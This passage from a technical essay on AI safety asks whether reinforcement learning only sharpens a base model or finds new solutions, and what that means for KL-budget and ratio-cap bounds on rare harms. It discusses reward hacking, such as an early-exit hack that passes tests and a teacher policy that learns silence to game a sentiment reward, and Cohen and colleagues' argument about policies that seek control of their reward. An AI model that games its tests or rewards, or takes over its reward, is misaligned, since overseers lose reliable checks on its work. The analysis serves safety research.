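If training only reweights the base model, cleverer sampling from that model should give much of the same benefit. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the base model's probability for each complete text to a power α and rescaling. With α = 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

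Nobody can rescale over all possible texts, so the algorithm approximates the result. It writes a block of text, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then compares the two versions using the base model's own probabilities and keeps one by a rule that favors the more likely text. It repeats the rewriting and comparison several times before moving on to the next block. The algorithm uses no reward or answer checker.

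Karan and Du report that, on three small models, this sampler nearly matched GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on MATH-500 and sometimes beat it on tasks unlike the training problems, such as writing code. GRPO draws a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Unlike GRPO, the sampler did not lose diversity over repeated attempts. Other researchers have since reduced the computation it needs. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with an approximation that writes the text once. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on positions where the model is uncertain, which made the method up to 12.6 times faster.

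A later test is much less favorable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the original sampler on two Qwen3 models and a Llama model, and also trained each with GRPO. On MATH-500, the sampler improved on ordinary sampling by 2.35 to 3.50 points, while reinforcement learning improved on it by about 13. On AIME problems, the sampler brought no consistent gain, and for the smaller Qwen model it raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. The sampler may simply work poorly on long texts.

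This weakens one piece of evidence for sharpening but doesn't refute the hypothesis. Favoring texts that the base model assigns high probability is a different kind of reweighting from conditioning on success, since the sampler has no information about which answers are right. Another result from Zhang and colleagues fits the reweighting view well. They forced the smaller Qwen base model to begin its answers with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, and let it write the rest. This recovered 35% of the gain from training on 120 AIME problems.

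### From pass@k to an amplification factor

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, or roughly 0.1% of the time. A trained model that always succeeds is then about a thousand times as likely to solve it. If training only conditioned the base model on success, the KL divergence is ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats. For the problems that Yang's starting models solved at least once in 64 attempts, the same reasoning gives a factor of about 64 or less and a KL divergence of around 4 nats.

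These estimates are rough. One success in 1,024 draws is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as one in 40,000, which would make the factor 40,000 and the divergence 10.6 nats. Both studies also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely tokens, so the success rates describe a slightly sharpened version of the base model. Bounding harm relative to the unmodified model would require sampling from the unmodified model.

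Even so, a factor of a thousand would be useful, because it would keep a one-in-a-billion harm to at most one in a million. But that factor applies to the overall probability of success, and the bound on harm needs a factor for each output, or at least for each harmful one.

### Which successes the policy favors

For a policy that always succeeds, one can split the divergence exactly. Write p_S for the base model conditioned on success. Since p(y) = s · p_S(y) for every successful output,

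$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \ln\frac{1}{s} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_S).$$

The first term measures how far training must move the model from the base model for it to succeed every time. The second measures how much training has changed the mix of successes, and is zero only if their proportions are unchanged. Pass@k gives information only about the first term.

In the date function example, suppose that the base model passes the tests 10% of the time and that one attempt in a million passes through the early exit. Conditioning on success would raise the probability of the early exit to one in 100,000. A policy that always uses the early exit also passes every time, but it makes the early exit a million times as likely while making success only ten times as likely. Its divergence from the base model is 13.8 nats, of which 2.3 come from the first term and 11.5 from the second.

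This policy only reweights the base model's outputs, in the sense that it never produces one the base model couldn't, but the safety bound still fails.

A much smaller change in the mix can still matter. A policy that always passes, and uses the early exit for a tenth of its passes, has a divergence of 3.1 nats. That is only 0.8 nats more than conditioning on success, but the policy's harm rate is 10,000 times as high.

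Some of the evidence does bear on the mix of successes. Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which depends on the average log probability per token, to measure how likely the trained model's answers were under the base model. The trained model's answers resembled those with the lowest perplexity under the base model. In Yang's random sample of derivations, a human confirmed ten steps that appeared only in the trained model's answer, and nine of them appeared elsewhere in the starting model's samples. Both findings suggest that training did not transform the mix of successes. But the perplexity test used 16 answers from each model to each of two problems, so it would probably have missed a behavior that appeared in 1% of answers.

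A small average divergence per token can also add up to a large total. Zhang and colleagues built a decoder that generates text with the base model but uses the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differ. The decoder makes this substitution at about 4% of positions and recovers 90.5% of the gain on AIME. These figures give a lower bound on its divergence from the base model. The base model gives each substituted token a probability of at most one half, because it rates some other token at least as highly, so each substitution adds at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An average response of 6,217 tokens has about 250 substitutions, which add at least 170 nats. Averaged over the whole response, 170 nats is under 0.03 nats per token.

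Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 100% needs only 6.9 nats, so nearly all of those 170 nats reflect changes other than a higher success rate. Many of these changes may be harmless, like opening with "Alright". The 170 figure is for the decoder, and the trained model's own divergence could be lower. But a KL bound of 170 nats rules out practically nothing, even though the improvement in accuracy looks modest and almost all the tokens come from the base model.

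A network may also be unable to condition on success, because that requires favoring patches that will pass over patches that will fail. Suppose honest repairs pass 60% of the time, the model cannot learn to predict which ones will pass, and the early exit always passes. Conditioning on success would make the early exit 1.7 times as likely, but the model cannot produce that distribution on tasks it has not memorized. It can earn more reward only by using the early exit more often, and a 0/1 reward does not stop that increase at a factor of 1.7. One arm of Yang's training experiment rewarded a correct account of a problem's physical setup, and the model learned to game the scorer.

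### Whether training pushes rare harms down

Defenders of the reweighting view reply that although nothing forces training to keep the successes in proportion, in practice it seems to favor those that were already common. If so, a rare harmful success would become rarer relative to ordinary ones, and its amplification factor would be below 1/s.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out one reason for this. GRPO learns from a group of N attempts at the same task, and it learns nothing if they all pass or all fail. Let μ be the probability that an attempt passes and τ the probability that it passes in some particular rare way. The chance that a group produces an update and yet contains no example of the rare way is

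$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that the rare way is absent. The other two subtract the groups in which everything passes or everything fails. With groups of eight, a pass rate of 10% and an early exit rate of one in a million, the formula gives 57%. A group has about an eight in a million chance of containing the early exit. Nearly every update therefore reinforces only honest repairs, and because probabilities sum to 1, the early exit's share can shrink even as the total success rate rises.

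Plyusov and colleagues simulated this with a simple policy that chooses among 128,000 options, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct choice rose during training for every group size. With groups of intermediate size, most of that probability ended up on a small subset of the correct options, and the other correct options lost the probability they had started with. Very small groups avoided this because they seldom produced an update, and very large groups avoided it because they also sampled the rare correct options.

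Language models show similar losses. Wu and colleagues found that trained models missed some correct answers that their base models could reach, and that their attempts converged on fewer distinct answers even when individual tokens became less predictable. A weak KL penalty doesn't seem to prevent this. When Yue and colleagues added one, single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without it.

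The reply works when honest successes are common on the task, the harmful success is too rare for the run to sample, and it earns no more than the honest ones. The date function with a 10% pass rate meets these conditions in a short run. But if the run is long enough to sample the early exit, the other seven attempts would all fail in nearly half of the groups that contain it, and in those groups the update would reinforce only the early exit. If the score also rewards fast programs, the early exit scores higher than an honest repair whenever both appear.

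The reply is weakest on hard tasks. If the base model can hardly ever repair the function honestly, there are too few honest successes to displace the early exit, and a group may produce an update only because it contains the hack. 1/s is also largest on these tasks, so both protections weaken there.

The token-level evidence also poses a problem for the reply. Zhang and colleagues tried using the base model's most likely token at the positions where the two models disagreed. Accuracy reached 14.7%, compared with 18.4% with the trained model's tokens and 13.2% with the opening word alone. Most of the gain after the opening word therefore came from tokens that were less likely under the base model than its top token, which would be unexpected if training only made likely text likelier.

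Favoring likely text also doesn't always favor common behavior, because a common behavior can be spread over many texts that are each unlikely. Suppose the early-exit hack can be written in only one way, as a short text with a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that the honest repairs have a total probability of 10%, spread evenly over a trillion longer texts, so that each has a probability of one in ten trillion. Karan and Du's reweighting compares whole texts, so with α = 4 the early exit would outweigh all the honest repairs together by a factor of 10¹⁶.

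Developers also have reasons to prevent the loss of rare successes, which would remove whatever protection that loss gives. They want models that keep many ways of solving a problem, and Plyusov and colleagues propose reducing the weight of updates on tasks where most attempts already pass. With groups of eight attempts, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. A rare correct proof and a rare hack that passes the same check get the same reward, so a method that preserves rare correct proofs will tend to preserve rare hacks too.

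## The case that training finds new solutions, so a small budget certifies little

The strongest argument for the expansion hypothesis is that the model changes during training. Training reinforces only what the model samples, but a solution that was out of reach at the start may turn up every few hundred attempts later in the run.

### How common steps make a rare plan

Suppose a plan requires 50 choices, and the base model makes each one 13.5% of the time (e⁻²), given that it has made the earlier ones. It then completes the plan with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so no feasible amount of testing would find the plan. But no single step would look odd, because the base model takes each one about once in seven opportunities.

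A policy that always makes those 50 choices, and otherwise writes what the base model would write, is 100 nats from the base model. Over an output of 10,000 tokens, that averages 0.01 nats per token. A developer who watched only the per-token figure would conclude that the model had barely changed.

Any particular text of 10,000 tokens is extremely improbable, including the ones the base model ordinarily writes. The budget a plan requires depends on the total probability of all the texts that carry it out. If several plans reach the same result, their probabilities also add up. A result that a million different plans of this kind could bring about would require about 86 nats, compared with 100 for a single plan.

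Whether training can reach such a plan depends on what earns a reward along the way. If only the complete plan earns a reward, the model never samples it, so no update reinforces it. But the separate choices may each help on easier tasks, and training can then make each one more common. Once the model makes each choice 90% of the time, it produces the whole plan about once in 200 attempts, and training can reinforce the plan directly. At 99% per choice, the model completes the plan 61% of the time.

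GRPO can pick out useful choices even though its reward covers only the final result. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out which way an update pushes any feature of an attempt, such as a particular step. Of G attempts at one task, let n succeed. Let k⁺ be the number of successes that contain the feature and k⁻ the number of failures that contain it. Leaving aside clipping and any KL penalty, the sign of

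$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

determines whether the feature becomes more or less common. If a step appears in three of four successes and one of four failures, the update favors it, even if nobody knows why it helped.

### Shortcuts that the base model had not learned

Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this process on a small model they trained from scratch, so they controlled everything it had seen before reinforcement learning. They invented a grammar of 20 symbols in which each rule expands a symbol into a string, for example l into dff. They first trained the model on steps that apply one rule at a time, in either direction. During reinforcement learning, the model had to shrink a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. The reward checked only the format and the final symbol.

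At difficulty 1, the one-rule-at-a-time solution fits within the token limit. Each further level adds a step, so the model has to find a shorter route. The base model made 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved 63% of the problems at level 1, 19% at level 2, 6% at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3 only, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

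Because the grammar is known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step. Early in training, successful attempts mostly applied one rule at a time. From about the 5,000th iteration, the model increasingly merged several rules into one step, and by about the 12,500th, merged steps outnumbered single-rule steps. The training data contained no merged steps. During training, the sampler considered only the five most likely tokens at each position, so the model built these new steps from tokens it ranked highly at the time.

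The merged steps depended on what the base model had already learned. When its original training data seldom contained several shrinking steps in a row, reinforcement learning never reliably produced merged steps. Adding more shrinking steps to the data didn't help unless they came in sequences.

A larger experiment used Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. The model first learned from supervised examples to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within a 128-token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. All of these solutions contained a valid merged step. The model also applied one kind of merged step that training had never required, on 7 of the 9 circuits where it was useful, but it never applied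 a structurally different kind that would have helped on 11 circuits.

A defender of the sharpening hypothesis can reply that the difficulty here comes from the token limit. The Qwen model could already simplify circuits, and training taught it to write less, which is close to what *What Outcome RL Buys* counts as finishing. The zeros in the grammar experiment are also limited evidence, because no success in 32,768 attempts at the two hardest levels is compatible with an average success rate of about one in 11,000. That rate would put those solutions at around 9 nats, far below 100.

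A safety bound, however, has to allow for a shortcut whether or not it counts as a new ability, because the trained model regularly writes something that its base model hardly ever wrote.

### Learning to combine known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, define a skill as predicting what a function does to a string. They first taught a model individual functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chain two of them. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions. The ability carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In a blog post, Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up with reinforcement-trained ones at large k only on tasks where the base models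 already do fairly well.

Two other studies found similar reuse of parts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using expressions with unfamiliar structures. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects and to combine skills in ways that had almost never worked before training. But their success rate stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. These results are evidence that training can produce new combinations of familiar parts, but they give little reason to expect new parts.

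Even the claim about combinations faces good objections. Abdulsalam and colleagues, who favor expansion, point out that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which may already have learned general patterns for combining skills. In other experiments, reinforcement learning failed when the base model lacked complete solutions. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. Supervised training on combinations first brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as many training tokens overall.

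Practicing individual skills isn't enough either. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on operations such as inserting an item into a list. Models that practiced single operations improved at those but not reliably at sequences of them, partly because an early error in a sequence corrupts every later step. Models that practiced sequences usually improved at both.

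*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, one that rotates the digits and one that changes the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly. Given 64 attempts per problem, none solved any of 150 held-out problems that combined the two. After the same reinforcement learning, two models still solved nothing, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, succeeded in 47.6% of attempts.

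Gemma's rare successes before reinforcement learning explain the difference. According to the logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That is at least six successes in 128,000 attempts, or roughly one in 21,000. If its true success rate on the held-out problems was similar, training raised it about 10,000-fold.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. Training only reinforced successes that the model had sampled, as the sharpening hypothesis requires. But a test of 9,600 attempts had found no successes, and a developer who had tested for a harm in the same way would have reported no sign of it. Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities depends on the base model's state. The same reasoning applies to each harmful behavior separately. A harm is much more concerning if its parts are common and its complete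 form occasionally appears in training than if it needs a skill the model lacks.

### Longer runs and hints from outside

According to Abdulsalam and colleagues' summary, ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can solve problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling. If these solutions build up gradually, short runs would miss them. In the grammar experiment, reinforcement learning did worse at first than imitating the model's own successes, and overtook it only later.

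*What Outcome RL Buys* disputes how much of such a gain is new. On the paper's main physics problems, ProRL v2's entire improvement at its own token limit came from finishing more answers. On problems that both models finished, ProRL v2 was also somewhat more reliable. Neither kind of gain requires a new solution, though the paper's strict definition of reach may have missed some new solutions.

Other methods try to make rare solutions easier to find. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that a solution with probability p takes about 1/p attempts to find. Its method, NudgeRL, adds a short hint to the problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem", which makes the model try an approach it would otherwise neglect. A second model writes the hints but doesn't have to solve the problem. An extra training term then teaches the first model to apply its discoveries when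 no hint is given.

With eight attempts per problem, NudgeRL reached an average accuracy of 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.7% for GRPO with 32 attempts and 40.2% for the base model. On one problem, an approach that GRPO had sampled only once became common under NudgeRL. The benchmark accuracies are for single answers, so they show that NudgeRL learns more efficiently but don't establish that it solves problems the base model can't. Lee and colleagues themselves say that an update only reweights sampled attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* reports a reach of at most 1.8 points for QuestA and KnowRL, two released models trained with outside help.

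Hints weaken one protection that rarity gave, because they let training find approaches that the base model almost never uses on its own. Suppose the base model uses some approach once in a million attempts without a hint and once in a hundred with one. The run needs only about a hundred hinted attempts to find it, and the extra training term can then make it routine on the original problem. That would make the approach about a million times as likely as it was under the base model without a hint, an increase of 13.8 nats in log probability. If the approach were a harmful shortcut, its rarity in tests without hints would have been little reassurance.

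The evidence also comes mostly from short, self-contained problems. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might let models learn something truly new. A 50-decision plan is also a realistic example for systems that take many actions before they receive a reward.

### The price of a new solution

A KL budget still limits expansion, however gradually training builds a solution. If a developer enforces a total of 10 nats for the whole episode, the trained policy can do something 90% of the time only if the base model does it at least once in about 96,000 attempts. A policy that used the 100-nat plan 90% of the time would be 89.7 nats from the base model, about nine times the budget.

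Because the divergence is an average, a policy could stay within the budget while following the plan in 10.3% of attempts and behaving like the base model in the rest. Even a budget of 1 nat would allow the plan in about 1% of attempts.

However, the same arithmetic applies to the solutions the developer wants. The table shows the smallest KL budget that lets a policy use a new solution 90% of the time. The last two columns show how often the policy could instead commit a harm that the base model commits once in a trillion attempts, under that budget or under the tightest cap on the amplification factor that permits the solution.

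| Base probability of the new solution | KL budget needed | Highest harm rate under that budget | Highest harm rate under the matching ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 5.9 nats | 23% | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| One in a million | 12.1 nats | 46% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| One in a billion | 18.3 nats | 69% | 1 in 1,100 |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 89.7 nats | 100% | 100% |

A ratio cap is informative as long as the useful solution is much more common under the base model than the harm. If the sharpening hypothesis is right, useful solutions are fairly common, so the cap can be tight enough to keep very rare harms rare. If training finds solutions that the base model would almost never produce, the cap must be so loose that it also permits many harms. In the last row, the solution is far rarer than the harm, and neither limit provides any protection.

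If training finds new solutions, the certificate from a small budget is valid but has little practical value. A model within that budget cannot regularly use the new solutions, and the model a developer wants to release will usually need a larger budget.

### Limits that do not cover the whole episode

A developer may also believe the budget is small when nothing limits the total, which can happen with quantilization. Applied once to complete plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.135 makes no plan more than 7.4 times as likely. Applied separately to each of the 50 decisions, it allows a factor of 7.4 each time, and these factors multiply to e¹⁰⁰. If the objective ranks the plan's choice first at each decision, the quantilizer follows the plan every time. Keeping the factor for the whole episode below 100 would require a q of about 0.91 at each decision, which discards only the worst 9% of the options.

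Several recipes for training models to reason with reinforcement learning omit the KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving away from its base model. Yue and colleagues say they left it out following DAPO, an open-source training system, and Oat-Zero, another recipe. NudgeRL's training objective also omits it.

Recipes without the KL term usually still clip their updates, but clipping doesn't limit the total change from the starting model. With a typical setting, it removes the incentive to make a token more than 1.2 times as likely as it was under the policy that wrote the latest samples. That policy changes as training proceeds, so the increases can compound. Eleven updates at a factor of 1.2 would raise the probability of a choice from 13.5% to nearly 100%.

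Some developers use only a very weak KL penalty. Abdulsalam and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, with the original pretrained model as a fixed reference, and their model still learned its new shortcuts. If that coefficient multiplies the divergence for the whole output, a 100-nat plan incurs a penalty of 0.1. Training would still favor that plan if it were the only way to get a reward of 1. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the exact trade-off between reward and divergence varies, but a penalty this small clearly doesn't hold the policy to a budget of a few nats.

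A developer can also lose track of how far a policy has moved from the base model by changing the reference model. Suppose that training has two stages, each with a budget of 10 nats, and that the policy from the first stage becomes the reference for the second. The final policy can then be 100 nats from the original base model, even though the two budgets add up to 20. In the first stage, the policy could come to follow the 100-nat plan in 10.3% of attempts, which uses the full 10 nats. In the second, it could go from 10.3% to always following the plan, which takes another 2.3 nats.

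This happens because each stage measures rarity against its own reference. Once the plan has become fairly common, making it routine uses little of the budget. Ratio caps are safer here because they multiply predictably. Two stages, each with a cap of 100, can make a plan at most 10,000 times as likely. With either kind of limit, though, a developer who wants a guarantee relative to the original base model has to keep that model and measure the final policy against it.

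### What mild optimization gives up

If useful solutions are already fairly common in the base model, mild optimization can keep most of the benefit. Best-of-100 succeeds more than 99.99% of the time on a task that the base model solves in 10% of attempts. If the base model solves a task only once in a thousand attempts, best-of-100 succeeds 9.5% of the time and best-of-1,000 succeeds 63%. A KL budget of 6.9 nats would in principle let a policy succeed every time on the harder task. The main drawback of selection is the computing power needed to generate a thousand answers and use one.

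Current training methods may not achieve this. The decoder in the previous section, for example, ended up at least 170 nats from the base model, far more than its higher success rate required. Limiting such a method to 7 nats might therefore greatly reduce its performance, even if the sharpening view is correct, until someone develops a method that achieves the same gains while staying closer to the base model.

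If reinforcement learning finds new solutions, a small budget limits their use however efficient training becomes. With a budget of 5 nats, a policy can use the 100-nat plan in at most 5.2% of attempts, and each further nat adds about one percentage point. A quantilizer or best-of-n would use such solutions even less often. Best-of-100 would find a one-in-a-billion solution about once in ten million runs. The limits that protect best against rare harms also come closest to ruling out rare solutions.

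If solving the hardest tasks takes 50 or 100 nats, a developer who stays within 5 will offer a weaker product than a competitor who ignores the limit. Customers can see the difference in capability much more easily than the difference in risk, so the careful developer will face pressure to abandon the limit. If training only sharpens behavior the base model already has, staying within the limit would sacrifice less capability, and the pressure would be weaker.

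The experiments so far don't show how large the advantage would be. The KL penalty that Yue and colleagues tried hardly affected single-attempt accuracy, but it was too weak to show much about the effect of a strict budget. Measuring how much performance mildness sacrifices would require training otherwise identical models under several enforced limits for the whole episode, then testing them on tasks that the base model almost never solves.

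## The case that a KL budget fails even when training only reweights

A KL budget keeps a harmful behavior rare only if the base model rarely produces it. Developers cannot check this for every harm, so much of their confidence comes from knowing how people behave, since the base model learned to imitate human writing. But the base model may give some probability to things those writers would never do. Training can then amplify that probability without adding any new behavior, so the sharpening hypothesis, even if true, does not rule out the harm.

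Cohen and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) argue that even an ideal imitator has this flaw in unfamiliar situations. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a separate problem that comes from errors in the reward and would remain even if the base model imitated people perfectly.

### Close to the base model, far from the people it imitates

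The KL divergence of one policy from another generally differs from the divergence in the reverse direction. Training a model to imitate people minimizes the divergence of the people's policy from the model's, averaged over what people do. This heavily penalizes a model that gives too little probability to something common, but hardly penalizes one that gives a little probability to something people never do. A KL budget limits the divergence of the trained policy from the base model, averaged over what the trained policy does. Neither quantity is the divergence of the trained policy from the people's policy.

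Cohen and colleagues show that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can each have a small divergence from a base model while one has an infinite divergence from the other. Suppose programmers never disable a test program, but a base model that imitates them does so in one patch out of 1,000. The programmers' divergence from the base model is only 0.001 nats. A trained policy identical to the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the programmers, because the policy sometimes does something they never do.

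The gap can be large even if the programmers' probability of disabling the tests isn't exactly zero. If they did so once in a trillion patches, a policy that did so half the time would be 2.8 nats from the base model and 13.1 nats from the programmers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states that for a KL limit to imply rare reward hacking, both the limit and the reference policy's own probability of hacking must be small, however rarely people hack.

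### Why an ideal imitator allows simple behavior

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues study uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction. Its hypotheses are computer programs that might have generated the demonstrators' actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start out as more plausible. The weights then shift toward programs that predict the data well. The imitator predicts the next action by taking the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

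Theorem 1 concerns what the imitator predicts after something happens for the first time. Call this event E. Any program that imitates the demonstrators can be modified to behave identically until E happens and pursue high reward from then on. The modified version needs extra code to recognize E, compute the reward, set a target for it and search for a plan that reaches the target. If this code takes Δ bits, the modified version starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

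Because E has never happened before, the original and the modified version have made the same predictions about every past action. No amount of data could have shifted weight from one to the other. The same is true for every program and its modified version, so the modified versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E happens. The imitator ξ therefore gives every sequence of later actions a at least that fraction of the probability that the reward-seeking policy π* gives it:

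$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \xi) \le \Delta \ln 2.$$

If the extra code takes 100 bits, the reward-seeking policy is at most 69 nats from the imitator, however well the demonstrators behaved. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent could follow that policy about 15% of the time and imitate otherwise.

More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest event that hasn't happened yet needs a longer description and Δ grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that Δ grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies on some very distant moments having short descriptions, such as "time step 10¹⁰⁰". They also point out that a policy can save its whole KL budget for after E happens by copying the imitator exactly until then.

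The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal reward requires bad behavior, such as taking control of the reward from people, and the agent is capable enough to see this. It also shows only that a suitable policy exists, and training might not find it.

A more basic limitation is that Solomonoff induction is not computable, so no real base model uses it. Cohen and colleagues reply that it formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure in that case is a reason to worry about imitators as they improve. The concern is fair, but the argument does not establish how much probability any existing model gives such behavior. It might be much less than the theorem requires of the ideal imitator, or much more.

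One could also object that rewards are unreliable in unfamiliar situations too. If a developer can extend past rewards to a new situation, perhaps the developer can extend past normal behavior just as well. Rewards do seem to extend further in some cases, since a person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if nobody would have taken the same steps. But even if rewards and imitation extend equally badly, the KL budget, which is meant to limit the damage from a wrong reward, would be weakest in the situations where the reward is most likely to be wrong.

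### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, played a student in a written conversation, and the policy they trained played the teacher. After each student reply, the teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. They measured the teacher's KL divergence from the same base Mixtral model. Each episode ended when the conversation reached 256 tokens.

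They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, as developers usually do, but had trouble tuning it. Once the policy found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, while a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. So they built a network that enforces a total KL budget for the episode. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

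With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it still used almost all of it to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

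Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages. After that, silence was the pattern of the conversation, and Mixtral itself predicted that it would continue. The policy in the proof of Theorem 1 likewise adds most of its KL divergence when it switches to simple behavior, and very little when it continues that behavior.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the 20-nat teacher over the base model in 11.3% of pairs, the 10-nat teacher over the base model in 15.3%, and the 20-nat teacher over the 10-nat teacher in 17.7%. It also rated the base model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher in 96% of pairs.

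The researchers then retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the divergence available per token, the teacher did not look more normal. Empty messages stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, since more of the conversation took place after the switch.

Judged by the ratio of probabilities, this is reweighting. A policy can show a behavior in every episode and stay within a 10-nat budget only if the base model shows that behavior in at least one of about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They conclude that the 10-nat teacher is probably more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral imitates.

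That conclusion depends on a guess about the training data, because nobody counted the relevant documents. Web text includes damaged transcripts and blank templates, so Mixtral may have been imitating its documents fairly accurately. This would do little to reassure a developer who trusted the model because real teachers don't behave that way. A budget of 20 nats also weakens the case for calling the training reweighting, because it lets a policy routinely do something the base model does only once in 485 million episodes.

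The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that training under a KL budget can steer a base model into simple behavior that people would rarely show. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, so the result doesn't test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward tend to be simple. The experiment also used only one task, with a reward that the researchers chose because it was flawed.

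### A base policy that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, from a 2022 paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrators by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Then it gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

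Suppose three hypotheses remain about how a programmer will handle a difficult fault. They give a 5%, 1% and 0% chance that the programmer disables the tests, and otherwise predict an honest repair. The pessimistic imitator never disables the tests, makes an honest repair 95% of the time, and asks for help the other 5%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the three hypotheses and give disabling the tests a small positive probability, which training could amplify.

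Two theorems support the proposal. By Theorem 3, if α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true hypothesis, that hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it stays, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. Theorem 4 follows directly. Lowering the probabilities in a base policy can only increase a trained policy's divergence from it, so a policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrators. A policy with a finite budget then never takes an action to which the demonstrators give zero probability.

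This closes the gap between the base model and the demonstrators, but a KL budget still only loosely limits harms that the demonstrators occasionally commit. A ratio cap would work better with the pessimistic imitator, because a policy that makes no sequence of actions more than 100 times as likely as the imitator does would also make none more than 100 times as likely as the demonstrators do.

Nobody knows a practical way to build the pessimistic imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses. But they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility. If all the models omitted the same possibility, even the lowest of their probabilities could be too high.

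The method also needs people to be available. Its requests eventually become rare, because the sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, but the theorem doesn't establish when they will occur. It also gives up some capability. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but accept that ruling out radically inhuman behavior could limit what a much more capable system might achieve.

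### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Researchers measured the damage from flawed rewards before anyone had worked out when a KL penalty prevents it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated one reward function as the true reward and trained policies on a simpler proxy. The two rewards agreed closely on the base policy's outputs. According to Cohen and colleagues, the true reward was a roughly quadratic function of the amount of optimization, with a negative leading coefficient, so it fell once optimization went far enough.

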